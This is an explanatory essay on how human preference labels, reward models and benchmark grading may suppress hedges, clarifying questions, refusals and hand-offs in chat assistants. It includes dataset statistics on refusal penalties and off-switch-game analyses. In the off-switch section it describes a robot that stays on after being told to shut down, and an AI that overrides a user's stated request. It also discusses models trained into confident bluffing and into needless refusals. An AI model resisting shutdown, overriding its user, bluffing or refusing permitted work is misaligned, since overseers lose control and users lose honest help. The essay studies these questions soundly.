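# How human preference data penalizes hedging, asking, refusing and handing over to a person

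## How choices between responses become a model's habits

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their manner from human choices. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks and train the model toward the kind of response that tends to win. This training helped turn raw language models, which only continue a text, into assistants that answer questions. If people tend to pick whichever response sounds surer, the training should also make models less willing to admit doubt, ask what the user meant, decline a request or leave a decision to a person. The evidence for this effect is good for admissions of doubt, contradictory for refusals, and thinner for asking questions and leaving decisions to a person.

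Suppose a parent asks the assistant on a pharmacy's website, "My daughter has a fever. How much paracetamol can I give her?" The assistant could respond in at least five ways, and each is best in some circumstances.

| Response | Example | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | "250 mg, up to four times a day." | The parent has already mentioned that she is seven and otherwise healthy |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but 250 mg is probably right." | The likely answer could be wrong, and the parent can check it against the packet |
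| Clarifying question | "How old is she?" | Nobody has mentioned her age, and the dose depends on it |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | Earlier messages suggest that the writer means to harm the child |
| Hand-off | "I've passed this to the pharmacist on duty, who will reply here." | She has liver disease, or has already had an unknown amount today |

Every response in the table except the plain statement is a deferring response, meaning that it holds back a full, committed answer. Abstention is also a deferring response. A model abstains when it declines because it does not know or because the question has no answer, whereas it refuses because of a safety rule or an ethical concern. The wording can be identical, so the two are easy to confuse in data. Hand-offs matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools instead of only talking. An agent escalates when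 it stops and passes a decision to a person. For hedges, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, borrow two terms from linguistics. A weakener is a phrase that signals uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", and a strengthener is one that signals certainty, such as "I'm certain". A plain statement contains no weakeners or strengtheners.

None of these responses is good in itself. An assistant that asks for the girl's age after the parent has given it wastes time, and one that refuses every medical question is no use to the parent. So a model that defers less after training may be better or worse, depending on which deferrals it has dropped.

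### From a choice to a score

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a label that records which response a rater chose. Raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users voting on a public site. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, describes an early set-up at Anthropic in which an annotator chats with the model, sees two candidate responses and marks a preference on an eight-point scale. The scale has an even number of points, so annotators can't mark a tie. The researchers then discarded the strength of the preference and kept only a winner and a loser. Arena, a site where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, lets them declare a tie. When annotators label every turn of a conversation, the conversation usually continues from the response they chose.

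The label carries very little information. Lambert points out that the winning response only has to be better than the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong. The label also doesn't record the rater's reason. It is the same whether a rater picked "250 mg" over "How old is she?" because they liked the confident tone, knew that 250 mg was right, or wanted something to judge now instead of a question.

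People cannot read every response that a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to the labels and let it do the reading. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the reward. The link between numbers and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of pairwise contests. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

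$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the rewards are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. If A wins 80% of the time, the gap is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.39, and if A wins 55% of the time, it is about 0.20.

Training penalizes the reward model more when it gave the rater's choice a lower probability. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If A's score is 1.39 higher than B's, the loss is 0.22 for each label that favors A and 1.61 for each label that favors B. When raters split 80 to 20 in favor of A, this gap gives the lowest average loss, so training settles on it.

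In practice, a reward model is trained mostly on single judgments of responses to different prompts, and rarely on repeated judgments of the same pair, so it has to find features of the text that predict the winner. If responses containing "I'm not sure" lose somewhat more often than they win, for whatever reason, the model can learn to score responses lower for containing the phrase, even when the doubt was warranted.

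### From a score to a habit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to change the model. OpenAI documented the classic method for its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train a base model on about ten thousand example answers so that it responds to questions. Then they fit a reward model to comparisons between responses, which covered 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Finally, the model writes responses to more prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

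Left unchecked, this last step would chase quirks of the reward model, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before. A setting called β fixes how heavy the penalty is. Lambert works through the derivation of the best possible compromise between reward and drift:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

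Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi^*$ is the same probability after ideal training, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For any two responses, ideal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where the gap is the difference between their scores.

The formula shows how a mild preference among raters could have a large effect on a model. With β at 1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds by four, so a model that began indifferent ends up choosing the favored response 80% of the time, exactly as often as the raters did. With β at 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by four to the tenth power, or about a million. Even a 55–45 split against hedging then multiplies the odds by 7.4, so a model that began by hedging in half of a class of cases would end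 up hedging in about 12% of them. These figures are idealized, because training runs only approximate the optimum and a real reward model scores a hedge together with everything else in the response. But the method does not guarantee that a model's habits stay in proportion to the raters' preferences.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For each preference pair, it measures how much training has raised the probability of each response relative to the starting model, then widens the difference in favor of the chosen one. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, which is why Lambert insists that DPO still learns an implicit reward model. Zhou and colleagues accordingly expected biased labels to cause trouble whichever algorithm a developer picks. In practice, standard DPO trains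 on a fixed collection of pairs, often written by other models, while in RLHF the reward model scores new responses that no rater has read.

### How much human preference still decides

Human labels are no longer the only source of feedback at this stage of training. AI judges are language models prompted to compare or grade responses in place of a person. Lambert estimates that they cost less than a cent per judgment, compared with a dollar or more for a human. They often follow written principles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, a model picks the response that better fits a principle from a written list. Newer recipes use rubrics, which are checklists for grading responses to one particular prompt. Verifiable rewards replace preferences with a program that checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks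 Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage by now.

Developers differ widely in how much they still rely on human choices between responses. NVIDIA still uses them openly. It trained the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3, a large set of human comparisons, and on Arena votes, along with synthetic safety data. For a later model, documented in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained several specialists and then distilled them into one model, which learned to imitate each specialist on its own kind of prompt. The chat specialist was trained mainly with RLHF, and it supervised 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second. These shares only roughly indicate its influence on the final model. NVIDIA also included dedicated abstention training for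 that specialist, so it evidently did not rely on preferences alone to teach abstention.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by contrast, replaces the conventional reward model with rubrics for tasks that no program can check. The model in training acts as its own judge, with only a small set of human annotations. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the stage called RLHF uses no new human labels because an existing open reward model supplies every score. The developers took prompts from a well-known Anthropic preference dataset but did not train on its labels.

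Human preferences can still influence training indirectly. A borrowed reward model carries over what it learned from its own training data. Rubrics can also carry human preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics earns reward when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Nobody outside the companies can measure this influence in the most widely used commercial models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that leading labs treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Human preference has probably lost most of its influence over mathematics and code but kept a good part of it over how a model talks, including when it hedges or asks clarifying questions.

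### The decisiveness hypothesis and its rivals

The decisiveness hypothesis holds that raters reward committed responses as such, and that this single bias suppresses every kind of deferring response. It is a chain of three claims:

- **Raters:** given a committed response and a deferring one of equal merit, people tend to choose the committed one.
- **Reward models:** models fitted to those choices give deferring responses lower scores.
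- **Trained models:** models trained on those scores, or directly on the pairs, defer less than they did before.

Raters' preferences can fail to become a model's habits at any step. Their dislike of hedges might be too slight for a reward model to learn, or a later stage of training might restore what preference training removed. The preferences can also shape one kind of deferring response but not another. Refusals are the obvious candidate for an exception, because developers add safety data to the training mix, as NVIDIA did, and such data presumably makes models refuse dangerous requests more often, however raters feel about being refused.

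There are three other possible explanations. First, deferring responses may lose because they are often worse: the hedged answer is wrong more often, or the question was unnecessary, and raters are right to reject it. Second, the labelling procedure may be at fault, since a rater who must judge a clarifying question before anyone has answered it never sees how the question would have helped. Third, the cause may lie in other stages of training. If a verifiable reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong guess, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that such a reward therefore cannot teach a model when to abstain. These explanations are compatible with each other and with the decisiveness hypothesis, and their relative importance may differ between hedges, questions, refusals and hand-offs.

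Each link requires a different kind of study. For raters, researchers can count how often deferring responses win in existing preference datasets, but the counts don't show whether raters disliked a hedge or the answer it came with. Experiments that show people the same answer with and without the hedge can separate the two. For reward models, researchers can similarly compare the scores given to matched responses. For trained models, they can compare versions of one model from before and after preference training and, to study hand-offs, put agents in situations where they ought to stop and ask. Zhou and colleagues did an early version of this work for hedges, examining preference datasets, an open reward model and models at successive stages of training. Testing rival explanations requires further controls. Researchers can hold correctness fixed to test whether deferring responses lose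 on merit, and change the task while keeping the same raters to test the effect of the labelling procedure. To find out whether some other training stage is responsible, they need copies of the model saved between stages, which few developers release.

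## Why a deferring response can lose without any dislike of it

A clarifying question helps after the user replies, but a rater who compares two responses to a single message doesn't see that later exchange. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant who won the football last night. Of the people who might send that message, 60% mean soccer and 40% mean American football. One response gives the soccer result, and the other asks which sport the user meant. Raters who had soccer in mind choose the answer because it tells them what they wanted to know. Neither response is useful to the other raters, so assume they split evenly. Then 80% of raters choose the answer, even though none of them dislikes questions.

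The answer would still win 60 to 40 if all of the 40% chose the question instead of splitting evenly. With an even split, an answer wins however few raters it suits. If it fits the reading of only 10% of raters, it gets their votes and half of the other 90%, for a total of 55%.

The preferred response can change if raters reply to the question and see what the assistant says next. Suppose the question leads to the right result for 95% of raters in each group, while the direct answer still satisfies only 60% overall. If the label goes to the response that satisfied more people, it switches to the question. A plain vote is harder to predict because most of the soccer group get the score they wanted either way, so they face a tie. If tied raters split evenly, the question gets 67.5% of the votes. But if they all prefer the shorter route, the direct answer still wins by 62% to 38%, because a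 majority vote gives one person's small time saving the same weight as another person's useful answer.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that something like this happens in real preference data. They show GPT-4 and Gemini each assuming one meaning of "football" in an ambiguous request, and they suggest that raters who see only one turn have trouble judging the value of a clarifying question. They call this speculation, but they also tested labels assigned after the follow-up turn.

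### When asking is worth the trouble

Whether the question deserves to win depends on what a mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the model would be right if it acted now. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong costs $L$, so acting pays $p - (1-p)L$ on average. Asking costs $c$, for the user's time and patience, and then leads to the right result, so it pays $1 - c$. Asking is better when $1 - c > p - (1-p)L$, which simplifies to

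$$c < (1-p)(1+L)$$

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the difference in value between being right and being wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, with $L = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, acting has an expected value of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ and asking has a value of 0.9. With the other values fixed, asking stays better until $c$ reaches 0.8 or the model's chance of being right reaches 97.5%.

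A wrong football score does little harm, so $L$ is close to zero. With $p = 0.6$, asking is worthwhile if the extra turn takes away less than 0.4 of the value of a right answer. A wrong dose from the pharmacy assistant could be very harmful. If $L$ is 50, even a model that is 99% sure should ask the child's age whenever the extra turn takes away less than 0.51 of the value of a right answer.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for an agent that can pass a decision to a person: it should escalate when its chance of being right is below $1 - c_\ell/c_w$, where $c_\ell$ is the cost of the person's labor and $c_w$ is the cost of an error. In the notation above, $c_\ell = c$ and $c_w = 1 + L$, because a mistake forfeits the 1 as well as costing $L$. The paper also proves that a consistent bias in the agent's confidence, in either direction, raises the expected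 cost. In practice, it finds that thresholds differ widely across eight models. If the model in the worked example believed it was right 99% of the time, it would act and get 0.2 instead of the 0.9 it could have had by escalating.

The person a model defers to can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) shows that if the helper is right with probability $q$, the model should ask only when $p < q - c/(1+L)$. The helper in the paper is a stronger model, but the same algebra applies to a tired human reviewer. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, the same as the model in the example, the model should act on its own, because asking incurs $c$ without improving accuracy.

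A one-turn label reflects the inconvenience of asking, $c$, much better than the benefit. The inconvenience is obvious because the rater has read a question instead of an answer. The mistake that the question would have prevented lies in a later turn, and a paid annotator with no feverish child at home would not be harmed by it anyway.

### Scoring that makes every guess pay

Automatic grading can penalize deferring responses with no rater involved. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an error or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, and abstaining scores 0. So any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries.

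In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute confident falsehoods partly to grading that marks answers right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining. They prove that under such grading the best response is never an abstention, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses on a ten-point scale, but the rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant. Several of the ten benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which can mark a confident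 bluff as correct.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below shows the results rescored with one point off for each error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, errors free | Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
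| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would help while the tests that decide leaderboard positions still reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) made the case against accuracy-based evaluation in the journal *Nature*.

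The proof is sound, but it only establishes how a test-taker should answer to get the highest score. It explains the habits of trained models only if developers tune their models toward these benchmarks, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The link is tighter when developers use the same scoring as a verifiable reward, because training then rewards guesses directly. The pressure doesn't come from raters in either case. Kalai and colleagues even cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Their framework also leaves out ambiguous requests. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about cellphones doesn't count as an error in their sense, so the theory barely applies to the football question.

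### What a confident tone tells a rater

Raters influence how sure a response sounds, and the usual claim is that they like confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for instance, asserts that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this bias. It cites earlier work and reports no measurements of its own. Even if annotators do prefer confident answers, they may be choosing them for reasons other than their confidence.

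Suppose a model's plain statements are right 80% of the time and its hedged answers 50% of the time. A rater who cannot check the facts sees one of each, and they contradict each other. If exactly one is right, the odds are $0.8 \times 0.5$ to $0.2 \times 0.5$, or four to one, in favor of the plain statement. A rater who cares only about accuracy should therefore choose the plain statement every time, so the hedged answer is never preferred, even though it is right in a fifth of these cases. It loses because the hedge correctly signals that the answer is less likely to be right. If the model hedged at random, the rater could not use the hedge to judge which answer was right.

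Training can teach a model to sound sure whether or not it is right. A confident tone then stops being evidence of accuracy, but a reward model fitted to labels collected before then will keep rewarding it.

Raters who can check the facts may still produce labels that favor plain statements over hedged ones. Suppose an expert compares pairs of the same model's answers, one plain and one hedged, picking whichever is right and flipping a coin when both are right or both are wrong. Only the plain statement is right in 40% of pairs, only the hedged answer is right in 10%, and the coin decides the other half. The plain statement therefore wins 65% of the time. The expert ignored tone, but a reward model fitted to these labels could learn to penalize hedges.

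Hedged answers may also contain less information. A model unsure of a date might write "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30", and a rater might reasonably prefer the exact date. Hedges may come with disclaimers, extra length or advice to consult a professional, any of which could lose a response some votes.

Showing raters the same answer with and without a hedge keeps the facts and level of detail fixed, but raters who cannot check the answer may still take a confident tone as evidence that it is correct. So researchers also need to tell raters whether the answer is correct. When it is, a preference for the plain version is weak evidence that they dislike hedging, since the hedge would only have made the user doubt something true. Wrong answers make a better test because the hedge is then a useful warning, which gives raters good reason to prefer the hedged version. If they still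 choose the plain version, they probably dislike the hedge, or at least reward the sound of certainty for its own sake.

Another option is to give raters feedback over many trials in which hedged and plain answers are right equally often. Raters who treat confidence as a sign of accuracy should do so less as they learn that it isn't one, while raters who dislike hedges should keep marking them down. For clarifying questions, the matching control is to show raters the finished conversation and hold constant the time and effort that the extra turn takes.

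### The off-switch game

The best-known formal argument for deferring to a person comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that has some value $U$ to a human, and it does not know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who does know $U$, either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only aim is to maximize the human's payoff. A rational human allows the action exactly when it is worth having, so waiting secures the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

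$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either way.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob might book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to her, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, with an average value of 30, and otherwise nothing happens, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel, but asking is still worth slightly more than booking outright, 40.5 compared with 40.

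Deferring raises Rob's payoff when it prevents a bad booking. A chat model trained on one-turn labels gets no such credit, because its reward depends on how the proposal looked to a rater. The theorem therefore shows why deferring can serve the person, but it doesn't imply that preference-trained models will defer. The robot also maximizes expected utility, and Neth points out that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to this.

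The result depends on several assumptions, including that Rob loses nothing by asking Alice. Asking gains him 8 in the first version of the hotel example but only 0.5 in the second, so counting a loss of just over 0.5 for Alice's time would reverse the second decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks permission before picking up each mug or touching a cushion. When giving feedback takes a person's time or effort, the best robot will sometimes act on its own.

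The human also has to be good at judging. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They go on to analyze a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

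Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to what is good for them. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if its off switch were pressed at random.

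A small chance of human error is enough to make a confident robot stop asking. Neth assumes Alice's reply is misleading with probability $\epsilon$. In the second hotel example, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, which falls below 40 once $\epsilon$ passes about 1.2%. In the first example, where Rob is much less sure, asking is worth $18 - 26\epsilon$, so he should keep asking until $\epsilon$ reaches about 31%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

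Private information is another complication, probably a common one for agents, which may have read files their users haven't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. Only the AI can observe which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations of operating system and code version are equally likely, and refusing to run the code has a utility of zero.

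| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code the AI has. They refuse on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth 2, so the overall average is 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the AI asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code without asking, since running old-system code on the new system does little harm. If the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to them. A hand-off that explains the situation is therefore worth more than a bare request for approval. Partial measures are less dependable. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication,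 can make the best AI policy defer less often.

Repeated play also weakens the result. Freedman and Gleave imagine a game of 100 rounds with one action worth −1 and another worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. A robot that maximizes total value will stay on, because it has 99 rounds left to find something better. The problem goes away if the human can also say "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. With several AI systems, one may act while another waits for approval, so even a short wait can be a disadvantage. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study whether AI systems would still defer in such settings.

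Finally, the guarantee can fail if designers give the robot a mistaken starting belief about what people value, as Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Gleave, in a comment on the post with Freedman, gives the example of an AI that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes, and serve vanilla. Making the robot more uncertain about everything isn't a good remedy, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

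## What the labels in preference datasets show

Several large preference datasets are public, so researchers can count how often hedges, questions and refusals appear in the responses raters chose and in those they rejected. None of the studies below counts hand-offs to a person.

### Hedges in four early datasets

The first such finding on hedges came from Zhou and colleagues, who examined the four datasets behind an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Two came from OpenAI, one of answers to questions and one of summaries. The others were Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dataset (HH-RLHF) and a synthetic set, whose labels presumably don't record human choices. Strengtheners were slightly more common in the rejected texts, as were weakeners, though Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favor strengtheners.

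| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contains a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Each pair has one winner and one loser, so these shares imply that texts with a weakener won about 47% of the time and texts with a strengthener about 48%. Zhou and colleagues also found that raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones, but chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. Raters were slightly biased against doubt but not in favor of stated certainty, so a model would gain nothing by writing "I'm certain it's 250 mg" instead of "250 mg".

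Training can magnify even a bias this small. Under the idealized formula for RLHF with β = 0.1, a model that hedged in 50% of a class of cases before training would hedge in about 24% of them afterward.

As in any such count, the hedged answers may have lost for reasons other than the hedging. This count also combines very different tasks. In a summary, for example, "perhaps" may report the original writer's doubt, and leaving it out would make the summary less accurate.

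### Features that nobody chose in advance

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first found the ways in which paired responses regularly differ, then checked which differences predict the label. This method can find patterns the researchers didn't think to look for, which a count of phrases can't. An embedding model turned each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtracted one response's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences using 32 features for each dataset, with only about four active in a typical pair. This restriction pushed each feature to represent a contrast that recurs across many pairs.

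The features start without names, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast in words, such as "refuses user's request". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match the autoencoder's values. A regression then estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning when both responses have the same number of words.

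The estimate compares pairs in which the first response has more of the feature with pairs in which the second does. Since the order is random, a change of −31 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other response about 65.5%. Movva and colleagues control only for length, so the estimate for a feature can include the effects of anything else that tends to accompany it. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. That makes it less likely that hedged answers lost just because they were false, although they may still have lost because they gave worse advice.

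They applied the method to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF and Arena, which are mentioned above. PRISM's annotators compared responses from 21 models, often on contentious topics such as abortion and religion. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values. The Reddit data consists of people's comments, with upvotes in place of a rater's choice. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset. The table below omits the seventh, the Tulu 3 training mixture, because its labels come mostly from an AI judge.

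The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, for the deferring side of each contrast. Where Movva and colleagues described a feature from the committed side, the sign is therefore the opposite of theirs.

| Dataset | Hedging | Asking | Refusing or declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | −14: uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −7: a clarifying question instead of direct advice; +3: a request for clarification instead of substantive advice | +14: refusing violent or illegal requests |
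| Arena | −21: cautious, noncommittal framing | −4: questions or caveats before answering; +3: a clarifying question instead of an immediate answer | −31: refusing the request |
| PRISM | −10: uncertainty instead of an answer; +8: uncertainty or neutrality instead of a definitive opinion | −5: a follow-up question | −14: declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic |
| Community Alignment | +1: an answer that depends on the person's circumstances | No such feature | No such feature |
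| Reddit | −8: anything short of a definitive answer | +9: a follow-up question; −31: a request for clarification or elaboration instead of concise advice | No such feature |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | −9: hedging or refusing instead of a definitive answer; +3: tentative instead of assertive language | No such feature | +34: refusing a harmful request |

In HH-RLHF, direct advice gained 7 points over a clarifying question, while expressing uncertainty or deflecting lost 14. Engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing them also lost 14. A model trained on this dataset could therefore learn to hedge less and to refuse such requests more often.

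Raters in HH-RLHF may have disliked vague questions but welcomed useful ones. One feature groups targeted clarifying questions with concrete suggestions and resources, and responses that had it gained 6 points. Responses that avoided a generic "tell me more" gained 4. This is only a hint, because nine of the 24 features in HH-RLHF had no statistically significant effect, and features with effects as small as these are the most likely to be among them. The features also explain HH-RLHF poorly, achieving 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance, compared with 93% on Arena.

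PRISM's raters disliked both evasion and strong opinions. Responses lost 14 points for declining to express an opinion and 8 for asserting a definitive one, but gained 9 for neutral, on-topic discussion of religion. The raters seem to have wanted the model to discuss abortion or religion without telling them what to think. Raters who rewarded commitment for its own sake would have preferred the definitive opinion.

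Questions made little difference on Arena. The two features that mention them have opposite effects, of 3 and 4 points. Only seven of Arena's 22 features were significant, and ten had larger effects than these two, so both may be noise. The Reddit figures also conflict, though the feature worth 31 points rewards concise, direct advice as well as the absence of questions.

Because each dataset has its own autoencoder, similar descriptions from different datasets may refer to slightly different things. Movva and colleagues therefore asked one AI judge to apply the same twelve descriptions to 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. The descriptions included expressing uncertainty instead of giving information, making the answer depend on the person's circumstances, and answering without a clarifying question. The effects varied greatly in size and often differed in direction. Reddit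 and Arena tended to show opposite effects to HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. For example, responses with flippant jokes were more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. The reversals that Movva and colleagues highlight in this comparison concern tone more than deferring. Direct, on-topic responses did well in every dataset.

A feature's effect can be misleading. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described their politics as center or left-leaning. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. For instance, someone asked what to wear to a formal event, and one response urged them to rent or buy second-hand. The annotators probably had nothing against sustainability, but a reward model could still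 learn to penalize it where it is relevant. Movva and colleagues see the same danger in HH-RLHF, where a model could learn to avoid all uncertainty although raters only wanted a helpful answer when one was possible.

### Refusals on Arena

The largest effect on Arena was the penalty for refusing, and the way the site collects votes probably contributes to it. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors can continue the conversation before they vote and can reject both responses as bad. They also write their own prompts, so a visitor who judges a refusal has just had their own request refused and has more reason to mind than a paid annotator judging someone else's request.

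Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 Arena comparisons in which the visitor voted after a single prompt. These made up about 86% of the conversations in the release, so most voters never saw what would have followed a clarifying question. Pasch labeled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted responses into five categories with 88% accuracy. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or propriety. A technical refusal cites the model's own limits, such as lacking access to today's gold price, and is close to what this field calls abstention. A disclaimer mentions an ethical concern or a technical limit but still attempts the task, so a technical disclaimer resembles a hedge.

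| Response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Some of the ethical disclaimers' wins came against outright refusals, which makes the disclaimers look more popular than they were. They won only 27% of the time against normal answers. In Pasch's regression, which adjusts for the two models, the length of the responses and their similarity to the prompt, ethical refusals reduced the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, technical refusals by 21, technical disclaimers by 10 and ethical disclaimers by 7.

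Responses that withheld the whole answer lost more than those that only qualified it, which fits the decisiveness hypothesis. The gap between the two kinds of refusal fits less well, since ethical refusals did much worse even though both kinds leave the visitor with nothing. Pasch suggests that people find ethical refusals moralizing or patronizing. Another possibility is that ethical refusals faced better rival responses. If one model refuses to write a story, the other may well have written it, but if one model can't access today's gold price, the other may have nothing better than an old or invented figure.

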